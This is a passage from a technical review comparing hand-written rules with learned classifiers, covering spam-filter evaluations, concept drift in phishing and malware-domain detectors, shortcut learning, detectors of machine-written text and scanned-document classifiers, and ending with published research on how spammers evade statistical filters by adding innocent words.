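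The best model on the Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of .60 with the full policy and .59 with past moderation decisions as examples. The researchers judged that only 27 of the posts broke the policy, so this difference is not meaningful, but the examples cost 2.7 times as much to process. Bluesky's own system had an F1 of .22. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini found 18 of the 27 posts and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while Bluesky's system found 3 and wrongly flagged none. Bluesky's system would be better by Graham's ten-to-one standard for false positives, but Gemini's 15 mistakes do little harm if a person reviews every flagged post.

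Majumdar and colleagues also looked at posts that two models labelled differently under the same policy. For example, one model labelled a crude remark about Christ intolerant, and the other labelled it rude. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision. Where one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the two researchers agreed with each other in only 40% of cases. A more capable model wouldn't settle such cases, because the people who wrote the policy haven't decided them.

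## Tests of rules and learned filters on email

Email is the only field in this comparison where researchers have run rules and naive Bayes on the same messages. *Naïve-Bayes vs. Rule-Learning in Classification of Email* (Provost, 1999) compared naive Bayes with RIPPER, Cohen's program for learning keyword-spotting rules. RIPPER builds a rule by adding one condition at a time until the rule matches few messages from other categories. It then drops conditions that don't help on examples set aside for checking, and looks for another rule for the remaining messages. One rule puts a message in a folder called CS328 if "utexas" appears in both the "From" and the "To" line.

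The first task was to sort 2,051 of Provost's messages into eight folders, matching the choices he had made by hand. After 175 examples, naive Bayes picked the right folder for 80% of the test messages and RIPPER for 67%. After 400, the figures were 87% and 78%. Another task was to recognise spam in a collection of 898 messages, 77% of them legitimate. Naive Bayes was 95% accurate after 50 examples, while RIPPER had still not reached 90% after 400.

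A keyword rule depends on a few words, and in 50 examples hardly any word occurs often enough to be reliable alone. Naive Bayes adds up weak evidence from every word in the message, which is probably why it learned so much faster. It also had slightly more information, because it used how often each word occurred.

The spam task was easier than real filtering. Several people donated the spam, but all the legitimate mail was Provost's, so words from his working life strongly indicated legitimate mail. He removed the "From" and "To" lines for this reason, but kept the subject and the text. He measured only accuracy, so nobody can tell from his results how many legitimate messages either program would have blocked.

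In the remaining task, hand-written rules had already sorted 17,360 messages from nine mailing lists, and the programs had to reproduce the sorting. This should have suited RIPPER, which learns rules, but naive Bayes had a small lead from 175 examples onwards. The hand-written rules were right about every message because they defined the answers, and their author had needed no examples. Provost therefore compared two methods that learn different forms of decision from examples, and did not test hand-written rules.

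Rules may also do better when a program combines many of them. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) reviews a study by Drucker and colleagues that included boosted decision trees. Boosting trains many trees in turn, each focused on the mistakes of the earlier ones, and combines their votes. The boosted trees were about as accurate as a support vector machine, which in its simplest form decides by a weighted sum of words, but the support vector machine was better at keeping false positives low.

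### Eight months of one person's mail

SpamAssassin makes a better test of hand-written rules because anyone can run its rules and its naive Bayes component separately. Cormack and Lynam (2006), in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, ran them separately on all 49,086 emails that one person, X, received from August 2003 to March 2004, of which 9,038 were legitimate. Each filter classified the messages one at a time in order of arrival. The filters that learned from X started with no training and received the correct answer after each message, as if X had corrected every mistake immediately.

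| SpamAssassin configuration | Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 17 (0.19%) | 3,802 (9.49%) |
| Naive Bayes alone, corrected by X | 15 (0.17%) | 840 (2.10%) |
| Both, corrected by X | 6 (0.07%) | 605 (1.51%) |
| Both, with no corrections (the default) | 6 (0.07%) | 2,999 (7.49%) |

The rules and naive Bayes lost almost the same amount of legitimate mail, so a stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the difference in missed spam. Cormack and Lynam also calculated a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the chance that a filter scores a random spam message lower than a random legitimate one. It was 0.80% for the rules and 0.15% for naive Bayes.

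The corrected combination made fewer errors of both kinds than either component, so it was the best of the three no matter how much worse a false positive is than a false negative. The drop to six lost messages is also hard to explain by chance.

Combining the rules with naive Bayes helped partly because the two misclassified different legitimate emails. Of the rules' 17 false positives, 9 were personal emails and none were receipts or other transaction records. Naive Bayes misclassified 8 such records but only 1 personal email. The combination misclassified 3 records and no personal emails. A friend's email may match several rules by accident, but its words usually resemble those in earlier mail from friends. A first receipt from a new shop may match few rules, but it contains unfamiliar words, many of them commercial.

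Cormack and Lynam ran five other learned filters on the same mail. At their default settings, these ranged from Bogofilter, which lost 0.08% of the legitimate messages and missed 6.63% of the spam, to CRM114, which lost 3.26% and missed 0.99%. Of the messages CRM114 lost, 135 were personal. Among the four filters most closely based on Graham's ideas, including Bogofilter and SpamAssassin's own component, most of the variation came from the choice of threshold. Comparing only the spam missed by Bogofilter (6.63%) and by the rules (9.49%) would greatly underestimate the benefit of learning.

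### Fixed rules and a learner that kept learning

Cormack and Lynam fitted a curve to each filter's errors to estimate how its miss rate changed between the first message and the last.

| SpamAssassin configuration | Fitted miss rate at the start | Fitted miss rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 7.73% | 11.37% |
| Naive Bayes alone, corrected by X | 2.51% | 1.74% |
| Both, corrected by X | 1.68% | 1.36% |
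| Both, with no corrections | 16.07% | 2.67% |

Nobody changed the rules during the test, so their miss rate rose because the spam had changed in ways they didn't cover. The miss rate is the share of spam that the rules missed, so the growth in spam from about 76% of X's mail to about 87% can't explain the rise.

Two bursts of unusual mail can't explain the rise in the rules' miss rate either. One was a virus outbreak around message 6,000. The other, around message 17,000, was "backscatter", the rejection notices that mail servers send to people whose addresses spammers have forged as the return address. Both bursts raised the miss rate in the first half of the test, so the fitted rise would probably have been larger without them.

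The fall in the miss rate of naive Bayes is harder to interpret. The filter began with an empty memory and received 49,086 correct labels, while the rules stayed as they were. Cormack and Lynam therefore compared fixed rules with a learner that somebody kept up to date, and two combinations are missing:

| | Left unchanged | Updated throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 9.49% missed | Not tested |
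| Naive Bayes | Not tested | 2.10% missed |

The result favours a constantly corrected learned filter over rules that were never revised, but it doesn't show that word weights stay accurate for longer than rules do. The miss rate of naive Bayes might also have risen if it had stopped learning after the first month, and the rules' miss rate might have stayed level if SpamAssassin's developers had revised them every week.

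The rules also had an advantage. Cormack and Lynam used the versions current in February 2004, so the people who wrote them could already have seen the kinds of spam that X received in the first six months of the test. Rules from August 2003 might have missed more than 7.73% of the spam at the start. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, describes a similar fault in learned detectors, called temporal bias, in which the training data includes examples from after the test data. According to the review, this is one of two biases that invalidate a large share of published detection results.

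Ageing during the test explains only part of the gap between the two components, because by the fitted figures the rules missed three times as much spam as naive Bayes even at the start. Some of the remaining gap may come from personal training, since naive Bayes learned from X's mail, while SpamAssassin's developers wrote the rules for everyone. People can write personal rules too, as Graham did when he exempted his own zip code, but X's filter had none.

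One could fill the missing cells by stopping a naive Bayes filter's training partway through a sequence of mail, and by running each new release of the rules on the mail that arrived after it. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* supports the first test. It contains 75,419 messages that reached one server over three months, and one version includes the correct answers for only the first 10,000. A fair comparison would also count the work people do to maintain each kind of filter. X had to judge his own mail to train one filter, while a developer can distribute a new rule to every user.

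### When corrections arrive late

Real users correct a filter late, if at all. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, measured how much delayed corrections worsen filtering. At TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, research groups test their programs on the same data. Nine groups' filters classified four collections of mail, first with immediate corrections and then with each correction delayed until the filter had classified roughly 1,000 more messages.

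The delay made filters worse at ranking spam above legitimate mail in 34 of the 36 comparisons, and both exceptions were on X's mail. For the filter that Cormack thought was arguably the best, the chance of scoring a random spam message below a random legitimate one rose from 0.13% to 0.37% on one person's mail, and from 0.036% to 0.065% on newer mail from X.

Part of this decline in performance is unrelated to drift, because a filter that receives corrections late has to classify its first 1,000 or so messages without any. One of the four collections also had an artificial order, since its compilers had altered recent spam to look as if it had arrived alongside older legitimate mail. The delay still made every filter worse on one private collection of real mail, and seven of the nine worse on the other.

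X's newer mail, from October 2005 to April 2006, was no harder for the filters than his mail from 2003 and 2004. Cormack concluded that spammers had not defeated content-based filters. But the groups had improved their programs in the meantime, and the filters were still receiving corrections. This is good evidence that people can keep a learned filter accurate for years, but it doesn't show how long a filter would stay accurate without those improvements and corrections.

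### A learner taught by the rules

By default, SpamAssassin updates its naive Bayes component by weak supervision, without corrections from the user. It uses the scores from its rules to choose which messages to train the component on and how to label them.

By the end of the test, this configuration missed an estimated 2.67% of spam, compared with 11.37% for the rules alone, and it lost only six legitimate messages. Its labels came from the rules, not from a person. Although the rules were increasingly out of date, their labels were still good enough for the learner to follow new wording. X's corrections roughly halved the final miss rate, to 1.36%.

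The fitted curve's fall from 16.07% exaggerates how much the default configuration learned. The curve assumes a steady change, but the plotted errors were substantially lower before the virus outbreak around message 6,000, then jumped. Viruses made up 49% of the spam the configuration missed but only about 8% of all the spam. The outbreak therefore raised the early part of the curve, including the estimated starting point, even though it happened later.

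The outbreak also revealed a weakness of learning from rules. Cormack and Lynam sorted samples of each filter's misses by type, which allows a rough estimate of how many viruses each one let through:

| SpamAssassin configuration | Viruses as a share of misses | Approximate number of viruses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 760 |
| Both, with no corrections | 49% | 1,470 |
| Naive Bayes alone, corrected by X | 11% | 90 |

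Adding a learner trained on the rules' verdicts seems to have roughly doubled the number of viruses that got through. A likely explanation is that the rules gave many viruses low scores, so the program trained the learner to classify similar messages as legitimate. The learner then lowered the scores of viruses that the rules alone would have caught. A filter trained on its own verdicts had the same problem, and viruses made up 52% of its misses. X's corrections prevented this, because the first few viruses he reported were enough to change the counts.

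The default configuration therefore handled gradual changes in advertising well, since some of the old signs remained and could be used to label the new ones, but it handled a sudden new kind of message badly because the rules contained no signs that could be used to label it.

### Filters left without retraining

A few early studies stopped training a learned filter before testing it. Cormack's review describes one by Sahami and colleagues from 1998, which used naive Bayes on words and some hand-written features. On a collection of available messages, split by date, the filter missed 1.7% of the spam. Another filter, trained on one person's mail and tested on everything that arrived the following week, missed 20%. That week's mail included only 45 spam messages, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 10% to 35%. A week is very little time for spam to change, and Cormack's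 explanation for the higher rate is that the collected messages were not representative of the mail a real filter receives.

Cormack and Lynam report that Androutsopoulos and colleagues trained a filter called Filtron on a fixed collection and then used it on one person's mail for seven months. Filtron missed 4.9% of spam in tests within the collection and 10.7% (173 of 1,623 messages) on the person's mail. It also wrongly marked 1.0% of the person's legitimate messages (52 of 5,109) as spam.

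This is the nearest available figure for the empty "left unchanged" cell, and it is no better than the 9.49% of spam that SpamAssassin's unchanged rules missed. The rules also lost a smaller share of legitimate mail. But the two filters ran on different people's mail, and Filtron's training collection left out most messages from regular correspondents and much of the repeated spam, so its errors may be due as much to the different source of mail as to the passing of time. The comparison can't show which kind of filter is better, but it suggests that much of naive Bayes's advantage in X's mailbox depended on continual training.

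More recent work on phishing (email or web pages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) often has the same difficulty separating time from source. *AURA* (2026) tested a learned detector on phishing emails from each year between 2015 and 2025. Its F1 score was .98 for 2017 and .92 for 2025. Its developers attribute the lower 2025 score to more convincing domains and messages written with the help of language models. However, all the legitimate emails in the test came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The 2025 score therefore measures how well the detector separates new phishing from office mail more than twenty years older, and it could do this partly by recognising the period.

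In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) trained classifiers on web addresses from 2016 and tested them on later ones. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, detected 86% of phishing addresses from 2016 but only 56% of those from 2019. It detected 57% of those from 2024, with slightly fewer false positives, so its performance did not decline further over those five years. The addresses for each year came from a different repository, which could account for much of the initial drop. When Fernando and Komninos instead split individual collections by date, training the random forest on the earlier part and testing it on the later part, it detected between 94% and 97% of phishing addresses. Those collections covered only one to three years, so the results don't rule out a slower decline.

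The clearest evidence of rapid decay comes from detectors of the domain names that malicious software generates to contact its controllers. *DRIFT* (2026) trained several detectors on one year's names and tested them on names from later years, keeping the size and balance of the training set the same for every year. All of them missed many more malicious names as the gap between training and test years grew. Detectors trained on names from 2023 started with fairly low error rates but got worse within a year or two, so retraining once a year helped only briefly.

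A detector of scam web pages lasted much better. *PP3D* (2025) describes one that classifies a page by its appearance. Its developers tested it, without retraining, on scams collected well after the training data, and it detected 97.8% of them at a threshold that blocked 1% of legitimate pages. The legitimate pages, however, were unused examples from the original collection, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would have blocked more legitimate pages as web design changed.

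The features probably explain more of the difference between these two results than the learning method does. Only a program has to find a generated domain name, so the name can be almost any string, and its author can replace the whole pattern at once. A scam page has to persuade a person that, for example, her computer has a virus, which limits how much the page's appearance can change. A hand-written rule that checked for the same fake warning might last equally well, but neither study included one.

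## Tests on new sources, populations and writers

In the eight-month email test, every message went to the same person, and the learned filters received corrections throughout. A firm that installs a filter trained on someone else's mail starts with neither advantage. Researchers have tested classifiers on new sources of images, online comments, scanned documents and machine-written text, usually without changing the classifier.

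### Classifiers that model the whole input

Waterbirds is a set of pictures for testing whether a network can tell waterbirds from land birds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water, so a network that relies on the background can get most pictures right but will fail on a duck in a wood.

Pictures with unusual backgrounds are rare, so an overall score hides a network's failure on them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test pictures have the usual background and 100 don't. A network that gets 95% of the usual pictures right and 30% of the unusual ones still has an overall accuracy of 88.5%. Testers can avoid this problem by dividing the pictures into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and reporting the lowest group accuracy, called worst-group accuracy.

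Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers rely less than discriminative ones on cues such as the background of a bird picture. A discriminative network only has to tell the categories apart. Once it can do this for most pictures using the background, its error on them is close to zero, and it learns little more about birds from them. It can then memorise the few exceptions. A generative network has to model the entire picture, including the bill and the feet, so every picture continues to affect its weights even after it has learned the background.

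For text, Li and colleagues put a marker for the category before each training example and trained a network to predict every word from the marker and the words before it. The probability of a whole text x in category y is then

log P(x | y) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

To classify a new text, the program calculates this sum for each category and picks the one with the highest result. For images, the program uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. It adds noise to the new picture, then removes the noise for each category in turn, assuming that the picture belongs to that category. It picks the category with the smallest error.

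The comparison used Waterbirds and four other standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether the person in a portrait is blond, and the training data has very few blond men. In Camelyon, it is to tell whether a tissue slide shows a tumour, when the slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. In FMoW, it is to identify how land is used from satellite images taken in later years than the training images, with the images grouped by region. In CivilComments, it is to tell whether an online comment is toxic, with comments grouped by the population they mention. The harder test measures accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and accuracy on the worst group for the others. The comparison included an ordinary discriminative network and three methods meant to reduce its reliance on shortcuts.

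| Benchmark | Ordinary network, familiar data | Ordinary network, harder test | Best discriminative method, harder test | Generative, familiar data | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
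| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier scored highest on all five harder tests, though it led by only half a point on CelebA. On familiar data, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on CelebA and much less accurate on CivilComments, where it would make 108 more mistakes per thousand typical comments. That is a large loss of accuracy for a gain of 3.3 points over the best rival in the worst group.

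Li and colleagues also tested other explanations for the advantage. Learning to predict text might teach a network more about language, so they trained a discriminative network of the same design to predict the words as well as the category. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task. Size doesn't explain the result for text either, since the generative network had 42 million weights and the main discriminative one had 67 million. Size is harder to rule out for images, where the generative network had 395 million weights and the smallest competing network had 26 million. Larger competing networks did no better on Waterbirds, but even the largest was much smaller than the generative network.

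Every network in the main comparison started from random weights, which makes the comparison fair. But most people who build a classifier today would start from a pretrained network, and these results don't show that a generative classifier would do better than one of those. A generative classifier is also slow, because it has to run the model at least once for every category. Li and colleagues call the computation required "impractically high" at present.

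### What this implies for naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is also generative but far simpler than these networks, and Li and colleagues left it out. They did compare two simple classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), on simulated tables of numbers. LDA is a generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each category and, unlike naive Bayes, allows for correlations between features. Each row had one reliable feature, one shortcut that agreed with the category 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features.

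LDA and logistic regression were about equally accurate on familiar data. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after training on as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had been trained on thousands.

The formula for LDA's weights explains why the shortcut counts for so little. When features are independent within each category, the weight of a feature is

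weight = difference between the category averages / variance within a category

The reliable feature averaged +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its weight with unlimited data is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut has the correct sign 90% of the time. If its value is always +1 or −1, its averages are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36. Its weight is then 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4, which is a twentieth of the reliable feature's weight.

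Raising the reliable feature's standard deviation to 0.6 lowered its weight to 5.6, hardly more than the shortcut's, and LDA then did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. A generative classifier therefore resists a shortcut only when another feature indicates the category more consistently.

The features in this simulation were independent within each category, so a version of naive Bayes for numbers would reach the same weights with enough data. In email, the problem of duplicated evidence returns. Suppose a firm's ten-word footer appears, always in full, in 90% of its legitimate mail and 10% of its spam. A network that predicts each word from the ones before it counts the footer about once, at 9 to 1 for legitimate mail, because the first word makes the rest predictable in both categories. Naive Bayes multiplies by 9 ten times and gets odds of about 3.5 billion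 to 1. At a second firm without this footer, a naive Bayes filter trained on the first firm's mail that also counts missing words would treat the footer's absence as equally strong evidence of spam and block almost everything.

Naive Bayes shares only part of the advantage of large generative networks. Because it sets each word's weight separately, one convenient cue doesn't stop it from learning the others. But it counts ten words that occur together as ten separate cues, and a new source is likely to lack whole groups of words that went together in the old one. The results for large generative networks are therefore weak evidence of how well a naive Bayes filter would work on another firm's mail.

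### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text constantly have to work on text from new sources, because companies keep releasing language models and people use them for new kinds of writing. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) collected human and machine-written tweets, reviews, scientific abstracts, news, student essays and stories. They produced most of the machine-written texts by giving eleven language models human examples to imitate. They then fine-tuned five pretrained networks, training them further on labelled examples.

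On held-out texts from the same collection, each of the five networks had a more than 99% chance of ranking a random machine-written text above a random human one. The next test used four collections made by other researchers and a stricter measure, which considers only thresholds at which a detector catches at least 40% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flags at most 30% of the human ones. A perfect detector scores 100, and a detector with no such threshold scores 0. The table gives the results for the largest network, DeBERTa, after ordinary training.

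| Test collection | Score |
|---|---|
| DACTYL, held-out texts | 96.2 |
| Student essays from other sources | 59.6 |
| Machine-written texts edited by people or other models | 23.8 |
| Texts on many subjects by 27 language models | 1.0 |
| Reviews and news by older language models | 0.0 |

The network scored 0 on reviews and news even though it had trained on both, so a familiar genre was not enough.

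Thorat and Caines also simulated a school's use of the detectors. The human essays included work in English by students at a South Korean university. With ordinary training, even the detector with the fewest false positives flagged 91.4% of the human essays as machine-written. A different training method, which directly rewards ranking machine texts above human ones, reduced this to 0.66%, and the detector still caught 84% of the machine-written essays. Both kinds of detector learned their features from the same texts, and much of the difference probably comes from the threshold, since every detector with ordinary training would have met the stricter measure's conditions on these essays at some threshold.

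El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, compare hand-designed features with learned ones, whereas DACTYL has only learned ones. They used 284 features that linguists and other researchers had defined, such as the ratio of distinct words to all words, the share of each part of speech and the number of named people and places. A linear support vector machine learned the weights of these features, much as a program weighted the hand-written ones in SpamAssassin. They compared it with Longformer, a pretrained network that they fine-tuned on the same texts, and with FastText, a simpler program that learns its own word vectors.

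The training texts came from ten human sources, such as news summaries and online debates, and from 30 language models. The new test used four other human sources, including film reviews and medical abstracts, and text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The training data included text from other OpenAI models but not from these two. The table gives F1, averaged over the two categories, and the chance that a classifier ranks a random machine text above a random human one.

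| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, new | Ranking, familiar | Ranking, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 hand-designed features | .832 | .811 | .969 | .883 |
| Longformer | .907 | .703 | .985 | .892 |
| FastText | .741 | .605 | .776 | .634 |

The hand-designed features lost 2 points of F1 on the new texts, and Longformer lost 20. But the two were almost equally good at ranking the new texts, so Longformer could still tell the categories apart and its threshold was in the wrong place. Someone with a modest number of labelled texts from the new source could probably move Longformer's threshold and recover much of the loss, but the hand-designed features would be the better choice if no labelled texts were available.

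The hand-designed features also did worse when El Attar and colleagues left one family of language models out of the training data at a time. The average F1 for the omitted family was .624, compared with .741 for classifiers trained on that family. For models from EleutherAI, a research group, F1 fell from .881 to .527. When the researchers left out a combination of family and text source, the average was .602.

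Most of the 284 features helped for some language models or subjects but not for others. The exceptions were the three measures of lexical richness (how varied a text's vocabulary is), the only group whose removal consistently hurt accuracy on unseen families. Researchers had good reasons for proposing all 284 features, but only tests on new sources showed which were reliable. This counts against the claim that someone who understands a category can name the properties that will hold elsewhere.

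Earlier studies often didn't test classifiers on new types of text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that in several reports of high accuracy from hand-designed features, researchers selected and tested the features on one type of text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) makes the same criticism of StyloAI, a detector that did well on educational writing.

Another comparison found no winner. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tested detectors on two collections, one with ChatGPT answers in five subject areas and the other with Mistral-7B answers to questions from an online forum. A classifier with more than 60 designed features matched the fine-tuned networks on the collection used for training. Some of its features relied on a language model to measure how predictable each sentence was, so it was partly a learned system. All the fine-tuned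 networks got worse on the other collection, and no detector was reliable when both the language model and the subject were new. Before training, the researchers had paired each human answer with a machine answer whose length was within 20% of it, because machine answers are usually longer and detectors could have used length as a shortcut.

### Documents from outside the archive

Many tests of document classifiers use RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The classifier assigns each page to one of 16 categories, such as invoice, letter or resume. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) took classifiers trained on this set and tested them on 1,002 pages from government records and the web. These pages belong to 12 of the same categories, but most date from after 2006 and many were never on paper.

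| Classifier | What it receives | Archive | New pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts | Text | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| BERT, pretrained | Text | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | Text | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| LayoutLM, pretrained | Text and its position | 93.4% | 91.0% |
| LayoutLMv3, pretrained | Text, position and image | 94.8% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | Image | 90.9% | 66.6% |
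| DiT, pretrained | Image | 92.8% | 71.2% |
| SigLIP 2, no training on the archive | Image and category names | 54.0% | 93.1% |

Whether a classifier used text or images mattered more than whether it learned its features. The classifier that used word counts lost 4.3 points on the new pages, compared with 3.7 for RoBERTa and 5.7 for BERT. The seven image networks lost between 21.6 and 27.9 points. Modern invoices still contain words like "total" and "payment", but they don't look like scans of old paper files.

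The results for SigLIP 2 show that a source is new only relative to what a classifier has learned from. This pretrained model matches images to written descriptions, and here it chose among the category names. It did badly on the archive and very well on the new pages, which probably look more like the web images in its training data. The new pages were also clearer cases, because Larson and Leach included only unambiguous examples. Four language models that read the text and chose among the category names scored between 78.2% and 87.8% on the new pages, close to the word-count classifier. A list of names is a very short written policy, so this is some evidence that a written policy can work on a new source without any labelled examples.

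Correcting the training labels helped more than most choices of classifier. Larson and Leach reviewed the whole archive and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. After training on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 97.2% on the new pages, a gain of 13.4 points, compared with a gain of 2.7 points on the archive's own test. Almost all the improvement on the new pages came from the handwritten category. Correcting the labels also widened the gap between pretrained networks and word counts, with RoBERTa scoring 92.5% on the new pages and word counts 85.7%.

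The word-count classifier improved when Larson and Leach added two features: the number of words on the page and the share of those words that the text-reading software judged to be handwritten. Its accuracy on the new pages rose to 92.1%, matching RoBERTa, but its accuracy on the archive rose by only 1.2 points. A held-out test would have made the features look barely worth adding. They helped because handwriting defines the category. The result would be less impressive if Larson and Leach chose the features after seeing the errors on the new pages.

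Classifiers can also sort pages in the archive without using the documents' content. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped an identification number on nearly every page, and documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category. On handwritten pages, for example, 99.9% of the numbers begin with 5. A program given only the stamps classified 69% of the pages correctly. Erasing the stamps from the test pages reduced accuracy by 3.1 to 4.8 points for the image networks, 11 points for Donut, another network that reads page images, and 0.1 points for classification by word counts.

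Removing the stamps from the training pages didn't fix the image networks' failure on new pages. Networks trained on corrected labels and pages without stamps were 1.4 to 3.3 points less accurate on the new pages than those trained with the stamps. Finding and removing one shortcut doesn't ensure that a classifier will work elsewhere.

### Whether familiar accuracy predicts new accuracy

Some evidence suggests that the classifier with the best held-out score is also the best on new sources. If this held generally, these more expensive tests would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on the harder test for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same trend as the discriminative ones, so their better scores on the harder tests were about what their better scores on familiar data would predict.

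CelebA and CivilComments were exceptions. On these two datasets, the generative classifiers did better on the harder test than discriminative classifiers that were equally accurate on familiar data, an advantage researchers call "effective robustness". Camelyon may be a third exception, but its results were too noisy to tell.

The document results suggest that accuracy on the archive is a fair guide for choosing among similar classifiers but a bad one for choosing between different kinds. Among the seven image networks, DiT was the most accurate on both the archive and the new pages. The three networks that used only text ranked in the same order on both. But DiT was 3.9 points more accurate than word counts on the archive and 13.4 points less accurate on the new pages. Larson and Leach call accuracy on the archive "a poor guide" to accuracy on contemporary documents.

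Even similar classifiers can rank differently on new sources. Of the networks that Thorat and Caines trained in the ordinary way, ModernBERT scored higher than DeBERTa on DACTYL's own test (98.4 against 96.2) but lower on average over the four outside collections (14.7 against 21.1).

Accuracy on a new source also depends on chance in training. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target and tested them on real radar images. They trained fifty networks by the same method, each with different random starting weights, and accuracy on the real images ranged from 73% to 92%. The method included adding heavy noise to the training images. Without the noise, accuracy ranged from 11% to 26%. They had used real images to decide how much noise to add, so the test was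 not fully independent of the training method.

Rainey and colleagues also tested whether a network's failures can be predicted from how unusual the new inputs are, measured by how far each input's learned representation was from those of the training images. For the four networks they examined closely, 48% to 92% of the simulated images without added noise counted as unusual, yet the networks classified them accurately. Only 16% to 32% of the real images counted as unusual, but accuracy on the real images was lower, so a warning based on how unusual an image was would have flagged the wrong ones.

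Choosing between kinds of classifier therefore requires labelled examples from at least one source that played no part in training.

### A test of who should name the features

None of these studies isolates the effect of having a person name the features. El Attar and colleagues come closest, because their two main classifiers learned from the same texts. But the hand-designed features drew on years of research by linguists, Longformer was pretrained on a large amount of other text, and the two classifiers made their final decisions in different ways.

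A fairer test could use a year of labelled mail from ten organisations. Two teams would each have 200 hours and the first six months of mail from five of the organisations. One team would specify features by hand and could consult published rules such as SpamAssassin's. The other would choose a pretrained network, clean the data and train the network to produce features. The same program would then fit the final weights for both. Comparing the results with those of a third filter, which used word counts and needed no manual work, would show how much each team had added.

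The testers would run all three filters on the other five organisations' mail from the last six months. They would first set every filter's threshold using the same small sample of labelled mail from each new organisation, because the results for machine-written text show that a badly set threshold can easily make a classifier look unable to tell the classes apart. They would run the test once with no further changes and once with monthly updates, giving both teams the same new labels and hours of work. They would also run the filters on later mail from the original five organisations, to separate the effect of time from that of a new source.

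If hand-named features lost less accuracy than learned ones when nobody updated either, that would be good evidence that authorship matters. If the difference disappeared with monthly updates, maintenance would matter more. The test would have to be large to detect differences in false positives. If one filter blocks 1 legitimate message in 1,000 and another blocks 2, 5,000 legitimate messages would produce about 5 false positives for the first and 10 for the second, a gap that could easily be chance. Each organisation would need to supply tens of thousands of legitimate messages.

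## How each kind of classifier is evaded

The hospitals and archives in those tests happened to differ from the training data, but spammers change their messages on purpose. Some of the mail a filter receives was changed because the filter blocked an earlier version.

Graham expected statistical filters to be very hard to evade. In *A Plan for Spam*, he wrote that spammers would have to make their messages "indistinguishable from your ordinary mail", which is difficult for a sales pitch. A few months later, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002), he described two ways past a statistical filter, by using fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. But someone selling mortgages can hardly avoid "rate" and "borrow", and spammers don't know the most innocent words, which are the names of a recipient's friends and the terms she uses at work. He predicted that future spam would be a bland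 line of text with a link.

But a message can pass a filter that adds up evidence even if the recipient would see at a glance that it was an advertisement. It needs only enough innocent evidence to bring the total below the threshold. With the invented figures for the bank's email, the words "mortgage", "click" and "free" in the first refinancing email make the odds of spam 200 to 1. To get below Graham's threshold of 9 to 1, innocent words must divide those odds by a little over 22. The recipient's surname, 50 times as common in legitimate mail, would be enough alone. So would five words that are each only twice as common in legitimate mail, which together divide the odds by 32.

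Graham's filter uses only the fifteen most telling words in a message, so adding weakly innocent words, or neutral ones like "onion", can't displace a long list of suspicious ones. But some strongly innocent words aren't personal, so a spammer could guess them without knowing anything about the recipient. In Graham's mail, "quite" had a spam probability of .03, and he listed "though", "tonight" and "apparently" among the words that were unusually rare in spam.

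### How many innocent words it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many innocent words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, then tested both on 10,000 messages that other users had received in early May 2004. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, a rate no user would accept, although some of these false positives were probably labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were even easier to evade.

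The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through. The ranges come from using four collections of English as the source of words.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
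| After about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages to the filter | 59 | 20 |
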